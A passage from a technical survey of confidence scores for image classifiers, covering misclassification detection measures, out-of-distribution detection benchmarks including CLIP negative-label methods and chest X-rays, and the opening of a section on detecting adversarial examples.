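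In this formula $\bar{p}$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, $w_i$ is the share of pictures in bin $i$, $p_i$ is the true accuracy in that bin and $\hat{p}_i$ is the recorded accuracy. The first term depends only on the classifier. The second, called resolution, is larger when the bins differ more in accuracy. The third is the calibration error. Binning makes this error very small, so the differences between scores come almost entirely from resolution.

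They also propose a measure of their own, the expected odds ratio. The odds of a probability $p$ are $O(p) = p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4. For each bin, they divide the bin's odds by the classifier's overall odds, or the other way round if that gives a number above 1. The expected odds ratio is the average over the bins:

$$\text{EOR} = \sum_i w_i \max\!\left(\frac{O(p_i)}{O(\bar{p})}, \frac{O(\bar{p})}{O(p_i)}\right)$$

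The expected odds ratio comes from betting. Oberman and colleagues imagine drawing one of four coins at random. Two are fair, one lands heads 15 times in 16, and one lands heads once in 16. A gambler who does not know which coin was drawn must treat heads as an even bet. Knowing the coin changes the odds by a factor of 15 for each biased coin and by a factor of 1 for each fair one, so the expected odds ratio is (15 + 15 + 1 + 1)/4 = 8. A score that carries no information has an expected odds ratio of 1.

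The expected odds ratio can differ greatly between two scores that have almost the same AUROC. Suppose that each of two classifiers has a score that sorts its predictions into three equal bins:

| Accuracy in the bins | Overall accuracy | Odds ratios of the bins | Expected odds ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15, 0.40, 0.80 | 0.45 | 4.6, 1.2, 4.9 | 3.6 | 0.79 |
| 0.40, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.63 | 2.6, 1.7, 58.1 | 21 | 0.78 |

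Nearly all of the difference comes from the second classifier's top bin, where the odds are 99, against 1.7 overall. For someone who acts only on the top third of predictions, the second classifier has an error rate of 1%, compared with 20% for the first. AUROC hardly reflects this advantage because it counts every pair of correct and incorrect predictions equally, including the many pairs in the lower bins, where the first classifier's score separates the predictions better.

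### How the scores compare

The next table gives Oberman and colleagues' results for several scores. They computed the Brier scores for MSP, entropy, dropout and human disagreement using 20 bins on ImageNet and 10 on CIFAR-10, and using 100 bins hardly changes them.

| Score | ImageNet: Brier | ImageNet: EOR (20 bins) | CIFAR-10: Brier | CIFAR-10: EOR (10 bins) | CIFAR-10: EOR (100 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
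| MSP | 0.115 | 13 ± 2 | 0.034 | 5.5 ± 0.8 | 26 ± 3 |
| Entropy | 0.117 | 12 ± 1 | – | – | – |
| Dropout variance, rate 0.02 | 0.136 | 8.9 ± 0.8 | 0.038 | 99 ± 66 | 32 ± 1.5 |
| Dropout variance, rate 0.005 | 0.168 | 1.3 ± 0.02 | 0.044 | 1.4 ± 0.01 | 7 ± 1 |
| Ensemble variance | 0.135 | – | 0.040 | – | – |
| Human disagreement | – | – | 0.039 | 3.0 ± 0.4 | 4 ± 1.4 |

On ImageNet, MSP does best on both measures and entropy comes very close, although both need only a single pass through the network. For a classifier with 78.3% accuracy, giving every picture a 0.783 probability of being classified correctly yields a Brier score of 0.170. MSP lowers this by about a third, and the better dropout score lowers it by about a fifth.

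These results are evidence against using disagreement to predict errors, but they do not show that ensembles are useless for this task. The table reports only the spread of the predictions, which misses pictures for which every member splits its probability evenly between the same two classes. The MSP of the averaged prediction would be low for such pictures, but the table does not include it.

The last row of the table comes from CIFAR-10H, a set of human labels for the CIFAR-10 test pictures. Oberman and colleagues used the entropy of the human answers as an uncertainty score for the network. The network tends to get wrong the pictures that people disagree about, but its own MSP predicts its errors better than this entropy does.

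On CIFAR-10, the best confidence score depends on the measure. MSP has the lower Brier score, while dropout at a rate of 0.02 has the higher expected odds ratio. The difference is in the most confident predictions. For the 2,500 pictures in the more confident half, accuracy is 0.9886 with MSP (about 28 errors) and 0.9983 with dropout (about 4 errors). Oberman and colleagues conclude that the expected odds ratio is the right measure for fine distinctions between scores when the classifier is very accurate.

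That advice is doubtful, because with accurate classifiers the expected odds ratio depends on very few pictures. A bin without errors would have infinite odds, so Oberman and colleagues add one imaginary picture to each bin, with a value equal to the overall accuracy. If a classifier is 95% accurate and each bin holds 500 pictures, a bin with no errors has an odds ratio of about 527, and a bin with one error has about 25. With ten bins, that one error changes the expected odds ratio by about 50. This explains how the dropout result can be 99 with a standard deviation of 66.

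Using 100 bins makes the odds ratio more stable, but each bin then holds only 50 pictures, and some will contain no errors purely by chance. Even a score that ordered the pictures at random would have an expected odds ratio of roughly 6, so the 7 for dropout at the lower rate is little better than chance. The better dropout score's lead over MSP also shrinks, to 32 against 26. The error counts in the more confident half are better evidence for dropout on CIFAR-10 because each covers 2,500 pictures, but they come from one small benchmark, and the ImageNet results suggest the opposite.

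### The comparison with an earlier benchmark

Oberman and colleagues also claim a large improvement over an earlier benchmark of uncertainty methods, but their figures and the benchmark's appear to measure different things. For MSP, their Brier scores are 0.11 on ImageNet and 0.033 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.34 and 0.18 in the benchmark.

The Brier score described above is binary, because it grades one probability per picture. The multiclass version grades the probabilities of all the classes:

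$$\text{Brier}_{\text{multi}} = \sum_{i=1}^{K} (p_i - y_i)^2$$

Here $y_i$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The benchmark's 0.34 is plausible as a multiclass score but very unlikely to be a binary one, since giving every picture a probability of 0.5 would produce a better binary score of 0.25.

Multiclass scores are higher than binary scores even for the same predictions. If the softmax values are exactly right and the MSP is $p$, the expected binary score is $p(1-p)$ and the expected multiclass score is $1 - \sum_i p_i^2$, which is always at least twice as large. The expected binary score is 0.24 for both (0.6, 0.4, 0, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), but the expected multiclass score is 0.48 for the first and 0.60 for the second. The change of definition could therefore account for most of the threefold improvement on ImageNet. Any difference in accuracy between the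 networks would also affect the scores. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classification with controlled risk, uses the multiclass score for the classifier and the binary score for estimated error probabilities.

Comparing calibration errors is more informative, though binning has the advantage of using labelled images from the same test set. On ImageNet, Oberman and colleagues report an ECE of 0.9% to 1.2%, against 2% to 3% for the benchmark. One of their tables lists 11.1% for CIFAR-10, which must be a mistake, because their text gives 0.96%. Binning therefore produces well-calibrated probabilities that a classification is correct, but it doesn't provide probabilities for the other classes.

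### A survey of 484 networks

The comparisons so far have held the classifier fixed and varied the score. In *Which Models Are Innately Best at Uncertainty Estimation?*, Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv (2022) instead compared 484 pretrained ImageNet networks, mainly using the MSP as the score. They later split the work into two papers, one of which covers 523 networks.

Comparing networks is harder because many measures also give more accurate networks higher scores. Galil and colleagues illustrate this with two classifiers that predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay level. Model A is right 95% of the time and gives every prediction a confidence of 0.95. Model B is right 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 when it is right and 0.4 when it is wrong. An investor using model B can avoid every mistake by acting only when its confidence is 0.6, but model A's confidence can't be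 used to identify its errors because it never changes.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 50% | 100% |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.23 |
| Binary Brier score (lower is better) | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| ECE (lower is better) | 0% | 40% |

Only AUROC favours model B. Binning would replace confidence scores of 0.6 with 1 and 0.4 with 0, which would bring model B's Brier score and ECE to zero. Its AURC would not change, because model B would still make errors at full coverage.

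For users who know what accuracy they need, Galil and colleagues also recommend measuring the largest coverage at which a classifier reaches that accuracy. They found a case where this measure changes the choice of network. EfficientNet-V2-XL has higher accuracy and a better AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM but can't reach 95% accuracy at any coverage, whereas ViT-B/32-SAM exceeds 95% at every coverage below 50%.

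Vision transformers did best in the survey, and only they could reach 99% accuracy while answering for more than 30% of the pictures. Networks trained by distillation, in which one network learns to reproduce the outputs of another, also did well. The survey covered networks that were public in 2022, and its rankings may not hold for later ones. Across all the networks, accuracy had almost no correlation with AUROC or ECE, so better accuracy alone is no reason to expect a more useful confidence score. Within a single family, the correlation was often strong, sometimes positive and sometimes negative.

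The survey also contradicts an assumption in the binning study. Oberman and colleagues leave out temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a constant chosen on held-out data, because they say it does not change their bins. Galil and colleagues found that it often improves AUROC considerably, which is possible only if it changes the order of the pictures. A small example confirms that it can:

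| Logits | MSP at temperature 1 | MSP at temperature 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, −10) | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| (1.5, 0, 0) | 0.69 | 0.91 |

At temperature 1, the second picture scores lower because two rival classes share the remaining probability. At temperature 0.5, the larger gap between its two highest logits matters more. The networks whose AUROC improved tended to have a temperature below 1.

### Misclassification detection in 2026

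The MSP is still a difficult baseline to beat. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) tests scores on altered and unusual versions of ImageNet pictures, where classifiers make more mistakes. ImageNet-C contains pictures with added noise, blur, weather effects or digital distortions. ImageNet-A contains photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong, and ImageNet-R contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of the classes. The task is still to separate correct from incorrect predictions, and the AUROC figures are as follows, in percent:

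| Score | ImageNet-C, noise | ImageNet-C, blur | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.7 | 84.9 | 69.8 | 83.7 |
| DOCTOR | 85.6 | 84.8 | 69.6 | 83.8 |
| Generalized entropy | 81.6 | 81.9 | 67.0 | 83.8 |
| Maximum logit | 81.0 | 81.3 | 66.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 75.8 | 77.0 | 62.1 | 80.1 |

DOCTOR, a score designed for misclassification detection, uses the squares of the softmax values and performs almost exactly like the MSP. The maximum logit and the energy score do worse than the MSP on all four sets. This fits the earlier cat-and-dog example, in which neither score fell when the network's outputs for the two classes were closer together. ReAct and ASH, which were designed to detect unfamiliar inputs and modify the network's features before computing a score, also do worse than the MSP on every set. Even the MSP is much weaker on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures selected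 because they mislead classifiers.

Another approach keeps the MSP but changes the training. *Confidence-Aware Learning for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) introduced the Correctness Ranking Loss, which compares pairs of training pictures and penalises the network if the picture it has classified correctly more often during training does not get the higher confidence. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) still uses this loss as a baseline and proposes a new training method for classifiers that combine several kinds of input. After training, the new method also uses the ordinary MSP as its confidence score.

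A third approach is to look for information that the softmax values lack. *ShiftGuard* studies confidence together with distance in feature space and reports error rates at fixed coverages of 50%, 70%, 80% and 90%, as well as AUROC and AURC. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) examines whether a prediction stays the same after a slight change to the picture. This consistency score could repeat the MSP, because pictures near the border between two classes tend to have a low MSP and to change class easily. The study therefore compares consistency with many alternatives, including the MSP before and after temperature scaling, the gap between the top two logits, and Mahalanobis distance. For some networks, it also trains five versions of the last layer and computes the ensemble's MSP, which reflects averaging, and mutual information, which reflects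 disagreement, to test the value of each separately.

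## Detecting inputs far from the training data

In misclassification detection, every test image shows one of the classes the network has learned. A deployed classifier also receives images that show none of them, and users would like those images to get low confidence scores. Researchers call these inputs out-of-distribution (OOD) or off-manifold, and often treat the terms as interchangeable.

### Off-manifold and OOD inputs

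A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is a list of 3,072 numbers, or a point in a space with 3,072 dimensions. Nearly every point in that space looks like static. The manifold assumption is that natural pictures occupy a curved region with far fewer dimensions, called the manifold. Moving along the manifold might turn a cat's head or dim the light in a room, while a step in almost any other direction adds static. An input outside the manifold is called off-manifold.

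Whether an input is OOD depends on the distribution it came from. In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define a distribution as OOD if almost all of its probability lies where the training distribution has practically none. In their experiments they use a simpler rule, and count a picture as OOD if its class is not on the classifier's list. If the training data are photographs, a drawing of a dog is OOD by the definition, because it is unlike anything in the training distribution, but not by the rule, because "dog" is on the list. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle both pictures and text, uses "OOD" for this case, where a known class has changed in appearance.

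| Input | Off-manifold? | OOD? |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of an unseen class | No, if the manifold includes all natural photographs | Yes |
| Known class in a changed style | Depends on the change | Yes by source, no by class |
| Pixel-by-pixel average of two training pictures | Usually | Yes by source, often unclear by class |

A new photograph of a known class stays on the manifold even if it comes from a different collection, whereas heavy pixel noise pushes a picture off it. (Whether adversarial examples are also off-manifold is a separate question.)

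Averages of two pictures, or interpolations, lie off the data manifold but not far from the data. The average of two cat photographs looks like a double exposure. If all ordinary pictures were a distance $D$ apart, a new one would be $D$ from its nearest training picture, but the average of two training pictures would be only $D/2$ from each. A nearest-neighbour confidence score computed on pixels would then be higher for the double exposure than for the ordinary picture.

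### Should confidence fall far from the data?

In principle, confidence scores can detect unfamiliar inputs because a network learns its classes only from its training images. If an input is far from those images, the network has no evidence for any class, so its confidence should be low and a threshold on confidence should detect the input.

High confidence can be justified even for inputs far from the training data. For example, a classifier trained on temperatures between −5°C and 5°C to predict whether a puddle is frozen should be more confident at −30°C than at −1°C. Similarly, high confidence may be justified when a network that has learned the shape of a dog from photographs classifies a drawing of one.

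Training does not make confidence fall on inputs far from the training data, even where it should. The loss depends only on the outputs for training images, so it does not penalize a high softmax value on any other input. A score that did fall reliably with distance would still miss unfamiliar images that are close to the training data, such as a fish of a species that is not among the classes but closely resembles one that is.

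### ReLU networks far from the data

*Why ReLU Networks Yield High-Confidence Predictions Far Away from the Training Data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2019) proves that the MSP does the opposite of what the argument requires in one common type of network, the ReLU network. A ReLU, or rectified linear unit, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. As long as the same units output zero, the network computes only weighted sums, so each logit is a linear function of the input. The network therefore divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and the logits are linear within each one.

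Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it away from the origin in a straight line. The line crosses only finitely many boundaries, so the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, each logit has a fixed slope $s_i$ and a fixed constant $c_i$:

$$z_i(\alpha x) = \alpha s_i + c_i$$

If class $k$ has the largest slope, its logit exceeds that of class $i$ by $\alpha(s_k - s_i) + (c_k - c_i)$. This gap grows without limit as $\alpha$ increases, so the softmax value of class $k$ approaches 1. This holds for almost every direction, provided no two classes have logits that depend on the input in exactly the same way within a region.

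In one dimension with two classes, let the difference between the logits be $3x$. The probability of the first class is then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-3x}}$$

which is 0.953 at $x = 1$ and differs from 1 by less than one part in a trillion at $x = 10$. If the training data lay between −1 and 1, the network would be most confident where it had seen nothing.

Confidence can also fall and then rise again as $x$ grows. If the logit difference is $3x - 4\,\text{ReLU}(x-2)$, it rises to 6 at $x = 2$ and then falls by 1 for every unit increase in $x$. The MSP is 0.998 at $x = 2$ and 0.5 at $x = 8$. At $x = 18$ the network predicts the other class with a confidence of 0.99995.

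The proof concerns the MSP, and other scores can behave differently. A logit difference of $3x$ could come from the logits $(3x, 0)$ or $(-x, -4x)$. At $x = 10$ both pairs give the same MSP, but the maximum logit is 30 for the first and −10 for the second, so a threshold on the maximum logit might reject the input in the second case. A Trust Score computed on pixels approaches 1 far from the data, because the nearest images of all classes are almost equally far away.

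The theorem also requires $\alpha$ to grow without limit, but pixel values have a fixed range. If that range is 0 to 1, a picture whose brightest pixel is 0.8 can be scaled up by a factor of at most 1.25. The theorem does not specify how large $\alpha$ must be, so the region where confidence approaches 1 may lie entirely outside the permitted range. In the example with the dip, limiting $x$ to at most 8 would exclude the whole stretch where confidence recovers. The limit on pixel values does not make a network safe, however, because confidence can also be high on unfamiliar inputs within the range, and only tests on actual pictures can show how often this happens.

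### The 2016 baseline

In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed ordinary test pictures with noise or with pictures from other collections, and measured how well the MSP separated the two. The unfamiliar pictures for the two CIFAR networks came from SUN, a collection of scenes. For the digit network, trained on the MNIST dataset, they used handwritten characters from Omniglot, printed letters from notMNIST, and CIFAR-10 pictures in black and white.

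| Familiar pictures | Unfamiliar inputs | AUROC | Mean MSP on unfamiliar inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SUN scenes | 95% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian noise | 97% | 77% |
| CIFAR-100 | SUN scenes | 91% | 56% |
| CIFAR-100 | Gaussian noise | 88% | 77% |
| MNIST | Omniglot | 96% | 86% |
| MNIST | notMNIST | 85% | 92% |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10, black and white | 95% | 87% |
| MNIST | Gaussian noise | 90% | 91% |
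| MNIST | Uniform noise | 99% | 83% |

Most of these AUROCs are high, but in these results confidence doesn't fall steadily with distance from the training data. Gaussian noise is far from any natural image, yet the CIFAR-100 network gave it an average MSP of 77%, higher than its average for real scenes and higher than the 66% it gave the CIFAR-100 test images it misclassified. The type of noise also mattered, since the digit network rejected uniform noise almost perfectly but Gaussian noise much less reliably.

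Their experiments on text were an early sign that unfamiliar inputs are harder to detect when they resemble the training data. For a network that labels parts of speech in newspaper articles, the AUROC was 80% for detecting words from tweets but only 61% for words from blogs, which are closer in style to newspapers.

### Near and far unseen classes

Later benchmarks separate near OOD from far OOD. The survey *Adapting Vision-Language Models Without Labels* (2025) describes far OOD pictures as clearly distinct from the familiar ones and near OOD pictures as visually similar to them. OpenOOD v1.5, which supports about 40 detection methods, has become a standard test of both kinds. *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) still uses its ImageNet version.

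For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far sets contain digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet pictures because they overlapped with the CIFAR classes. For ImageNet, the near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 pictures from 980 other classes, and NINCO, with 5,879 pictures that its makers checked by hand. The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. The table gives the average AUROC for each group, in percent:

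| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Maximum logit | 87.5 | 91.1 | 76.5 | 89.6 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| GradNorm | 54.9 | 57.6 | 73.0 | 90.3 |
| ASH | 75.3 | 78.5 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

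On ImageNet, the energy score's far AUROC is about 4 points higher than the MSP's, but their near AUROCs are practically the same. ASH is the best score in the table on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, however, ASH does much worse than the MSP, and GradNorm is barely better than chance.

All seven scores do better on the far groups, but for ImageNet this is partly because of how the groups were defined. ImageNet has 1,000 varied classes, and Zhang and colleagues found it hard to decide from content alone what counts as near, so they grouped the sets by how well detectors performed on them. The ImageNet gap therefore isn't independent evidence that inputs similar to the training data are harder to detect. The CIFAR-10 groups are based on content, and their gap is only 2 to 6 points.

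OpenOOD also has a full-spectrum test, which adds images of known classes in a changed style to the familiar side, including corrupted photographs, drawings and a newly collected set of ImageNet pictures. The MSP's near AUROC on ImageNet drops from 76.0% to 60.8%, and its far AUROC from 85.2% to 72.3%. Zhang and colleagues regard this as a failure, since a person would still recognise a blurry dog as a dog. But the classifier's accuracy on the familiar side also falls, from 76.2% to 54.4%. Rejecting a drawing that the classifier got wrong counts as a mistake in the full-spectrum test, even though it spares the user an error. Benchmarks that combine OOD detection with misclassification detection avoid this conflict.

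### A harder test from inside ImageNet

The newest benchmark, from *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026), takes its unfamiliar pictures from ImageNet itself. It started with 2,597 validation pictures that an earlier relabelling project had not assigned to any ImageNet class. Annotators identified 655 of them as specific things outside the 1,000 classes, including a Denison barb, a small fish that ImageNet had labelled as an electric ray.

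Rozumnyi and colleagues tested eight classifiers with 21 scores. The most accurate classifier, EVA02-L, gave these results:

| OOD set | Group in OpenOOD | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist (plants) | far | 1.2% | 99.8% |
| OpenImage-O | far | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| Textures | far | 21.2% | 94.1% |
| NINCO | near | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| SSB-hard | near | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | – | 65.0% | 84.2% |

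Each figure comes from whichever of the 21 scores did best on that set and measure. This makes the results optimistic, because a user has to choose a score before knowing which unfamiliar pictures will arrive. Even so, almost two thirds of the Fi-ImageNet-1k pictures pass a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar ones. With 655 pictures, chance could shift this figure by nearly 4 points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap between this set and the others.

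Textures, a far set, has a higher FPR95 than NINCO, a near set. This may be partly because the older sets contain some pictures of ImageNet classes, which are counted as errors when a good detector accepts them. On a combined set of cleaned samples from eleven older benchmarks, the best FPR95 was 12.2%.

The good results on SSB-hard also need a caveat, because EVA02-L had probably already learned many of its "unseen" classes. These classes come from ImageNet-21k, a larger collection on which the network trained before its final training on the 1,000 classes.

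Fi-ImageNet-1k may be hard for a different reason. Other benchmarks collect their unfamiliar pictures separately, so a detector can exploit differences in style or source. In Fi-ImageNet-1k, the familiar and unfamiliar pictures come from the same collection, and people had already mistaken the unfamiliar ones for ImageNet classes. The ImageNet training set probably contains similar mistakes. If so, some networks have learned from labelled examples that a Denison barb is an electric ray. Their high confidence on such pictures would then come from training on similar ones, and arguments about distance from the training data would not apply.

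### Vision-language models

A vision-language model such as CLIP learns from pictures paired with text. To classify a picture, it compares the picture with the name of each class and chooses the most similar name. Applying a softmax to these similarities gives a version of the MSP called maximum concept matching (MCM), which requires no further training on the classes.

Such a model can also compare the picture with names that are not on the list. A method called NegLabel adds a vocabulary of these negative labels and computes the share of the total similarity that belongs to the real classes:

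$$s(x) = \frac{\sum_{c} e^{\text{sim}(x,c)/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{\text{sim}(x,c)/\tau} + \sum_{m} e^{\text{sim}(x,m)/\tau}}$$

The first sum covers the classes $c$, and the last covers the negative labels $m$. The temperature $\tau$ is 0.01, so small differences in similarity matter. If a picture's similarity is 0.30 to the class "electric ray" and 0.32 to the negative label "Denison barb", and all other terms are negligible, $s(x)$ is only 0.12. The negative labels add a "none of these" option, which an ordinary softmax lacks.

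Everything then depends on the vocabulary. Rozumnyi and colleagues tried several on Fi-ImageNet-1k with eight vision-language models, and obtained these FPR95 values:

| Negative labels | Average of eight models | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| None (best of seven ordinary scores) | 77.8% | 71.8% |
| Words from WordNet, a lexical database | 74.6% | 68.9% |
| Outlier categories suggested by a language model | 70.2% | 64.6% |
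| Close relatives of each class, from a language model | 58.6% | 51.3% |
| The correct names of the 655 pictures | 13.8% | 6.0% |

WordNet labels help little because NegLabel selects words unlike any class name, and these pictures show close relatives of the classes. The method in the last row uses the correct answers, so it is not a usable detector. Rozumnyi and colleagues conclude from its result that the models recognise the pictures well enough and lack only the right vocabulary. This is probably too optimistic, because a vocabulary that covered every possible relative would be much longer than the 522 correct names and would also match some familiar pictures.

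*Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem with existing vocabularies. In one case, an ImageNet picture of a triceratops was more similar to "Amauropelta", a genus of ferns, than to its own class name. In other cases, no single negative label matched the picture better than the correct class did, but thousands of weak matches together outweighed it. Xu and colleagues therefore keep a negative label only if it is farther from the average picture of every class than that class's own name is. They report that their full method, which also adds labels based on pictures it meets during testing, improves near-OOD AUROC by 5.50% and lowers FPR95 by 2.09%.

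Gains on ImageNet may not carry over to other classes. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scores with CLIP on seventeen sets of familiar pictures. Every score had an FPR95 above 80% on at least one set. NegLabel's FPR95 was 13.1 points lower than MCM's on ImageNet, but 6.8 points higher on CIFAR-100 and 38.4 points higher on MNIST. NegLabel's procedure for choosing negative labels selected nearly the same words each time.

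De la Jara and colleagues attribute many of the reversals to the difference between the level of the best match, which the maximum logit measures, and its sharpness, which MCM measures. Sharpness is how far the best match stands above the others. On a set of bird species, level separates familiar from unfamiliar pictures almost perfectly, with an FPR95 of 2% for the maximum logit against 23% for MCM. Sharpness works better on ImageNet, and the maximum logit did increasingly worse than MCM as the researchers added ImageNet classes. At least for CLIP, this goes against the hypothesis that logit scores gain an advantage when there are many classes.

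One remedy is to convert the level, the sharpness and an existing score into percentiles among familiar pictures and use the lowest of the three, so a picture passes only if it looks normal on all of them. This reduced MCM's average FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%, but almost a third of unfamiliar pictures still pass.

The best score can also depend on the unfamiliar images, even when the model and the familiar classes stay the same. With one large CLIP model, *ClusterMine* (2025) reports an FPR95 of 31% on Textures for Mahalanobis distance and 52% for the maximum logit. On iNaturalist the order reverses, with 90% for Mahalanobis distance and 42% for the maximum logit. Mahalanobis distance still has an AUROC of 87% on iNaturalist, so AUROC alone would not reveal that the usual threshold accepts 90% of the unfamiliar images as familiar.

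Unseen classes are also harder to define for models trained on huge collections of captioned pictures. *What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) therefore defines unfamiliarity separately for each model. It counts a concept as recognised in a picture if the similarity between the two exceeds a threshold set using 2,000 unrelated pictures. Across 37 models, recognition rates ranged from 1.3% to 79.8% on the full set of 30,752 pictures, and from 0.5% to 59.6% on a harder subset. Newer models were not consistently better. On the full set, models from 2024 averaged 74.6% and those from 2025 averaged 72.5%. The test is strict, because a model could match a picture to the correct phrase better than to any other and still fall below the threshold.

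### From photographs to chest X-rays

A change of subject can reorder the scores even more drastically. Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, first tested several scores on a CIFAR-10 classifier, with house numbers as the unfamiliar pictures. They then turned to CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. One classifier learned to tell an enlarged heart from a collapsed lung, and the unfamiliar X-rays showed fractures. Another learned to tell lung opacity from fluid around the lung, and the unfamiliar X-rays showed fractures or pneumonia. The AUROC figures, in percent, are averages over three training runs:

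| Score | House numbers | Fractures | Fractures or pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 93.9 | 67.8 | 45.8 |
| MSP of an ensemble | 96.0 | 70.4 | 44.5 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.4 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| ODIN | 96.4 | 84.1 | 86.2 |
| ODIN, temperature only | 95.1 | 67.8 | 44.4 |
| ODIN, pixel changes only | 96.8 | 84.1 | 86.5 |

Mahalanobis distance was the best single-network score on house numbers and the worst on fractures. Berger and colleagues first suspected that the cause was the number of features, which was about ten times larger in the X-ray network, but reducing it did not help. When they plotted the features, the CIFAR-10 classes formed separate clusters, while the two X-ray classes were less distinct and overlapped with the fractures. Mahalanobis distance assumes that each class forms one Gaussian cloud, so it fits the X-ray features poorly.

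In the last column, the MSP is slightly worse than chance, so the classifier tended to be more confident about the unfamiliar X-rays. That confidence may be partly reasonable. Pneumonia usually appears on an X-ray as an opacity in the lung, so "lung opacity" can be a sensible answer even when the benchmark treats the X-ray as unfamiliar.

Besides raising the temperature, ODIN changes each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the largest softmax value, on the assumption that this raises confidence more for familiar pictures. In the table, these pixel changes seem to matter more than the temperature, although earlier work credited the temperature with ODIN's success. The X-ray results are not a fair test of the temperature, because with only two classes, dividing the logits by a constant cannot change how the MSP ranks pictures. Apart from numerical error, the "temperature only" row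 had to match the MSP. The house numbers are a better test, and on them the pixel changes add 2.9 points and the temperature adds 1.2.

Berger and colleagues describe ODIN as consistently beneficial, but Zhang and colleagues later found that it scored below the MSP on both the near and far sets in the CIFAR-10 version of OpenOOD. ODIN's AUROC was 82.9% on the near sets and 88.0% on the far ones.

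## Detecting adversarial examples

Confidence scores would also help against attackers if adversarial examples were themselves a kind of unfamiliar picture. The argument for using them this way has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Adversarial examples lie off the manifold of natural images.
2. A confidence score is low for inputs off the manifold.
3. A low score therefore reveals an adversarial example.

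*Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (Feinman, Curtin and colleagues, 2017) explains why an attack should lead off the manifold. Moving along the manifold can change what a picture shows, for example by turning one digit into another. An attack changes the classifier's answer but not a person's, so it should move the picture in some other direction. *Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) adds that the boundaries between a classifier's classes continue off the manifold. A picture can be far from every boundary along the manifold but close to one in a direction that leads off it.

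Even if adversarial examples lie off the data manifold and images off the manifold receive low confidence scores, a low score does not prove that someone has attacked the image, because noisy photographs also lie off the manifold. A low score is still a reason to withhold a prediction.

### Adversarial examples on and off the manifold

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the first premise in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* by building a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, then shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. For each attacked letter, they searched for the closest picture the program could have drawn of the same letter in the same font. It was almost always the original picture, so the attack had moved the letter almost straight off the manifold. They found the same on EMNIST, a collection of handwritten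 characters, where they had to approximate the manifold from each picture's 50 nearest neighbours.

This supports the premise, but random noise would give nearly the same result. A 28-by-28-pixel image has 784 dimensions. If the manifold near it has at most 50 dimensions, a random change has about 97% of its length off the manifold. Distance from the manifold may therefore distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but not from images with harmless noise. The attacks were also strong, since they could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

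Stutz and colleagues also found adversarial examples on or near the manifold. They trained a generator for each class and searched its possible outputs for images that the classifier got wrong. The resulting changes are meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8 or the collar of a pullover. These examples were much harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples, and some were not strictly on the manifold because the generators only approximate it.

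On-manifold adversarial examples are essentially ordinary misclassifications that someone has searched for. Malinin and Gales argue that no classifier can avoid them, because even the best one makes some errors on natural images. A score that measures distance from the manifold cannot detect these examples, but one that predicts misclassifications might, since Malinin and Gales expect them to lie near the boundaries between classes.

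### Density and dropout uncertainty

The second premise requires a score that is low off the manifold. The MSP is a poor candidate, because it can approach 1 far from the training data. Feinman and colleagues instead combine dropout variance, computed from 50 passes, with a density score:

$$K(x) = \sum_{x_i \in X_{\hat{y}}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert h(x) - h(x_i)\rVert^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_{\hat{y}}$ contains the training pictures of the predicted class, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly their influence fades with distance. If $\sigma$ is 1, a training picture at distance 1 adds 0.37 to the score and one at distance 3 adds only 0.0001. Density depends on both the absolute distance and the prediction, so a picture that the classifier calls a cat has low density if its features lie among the dogs.

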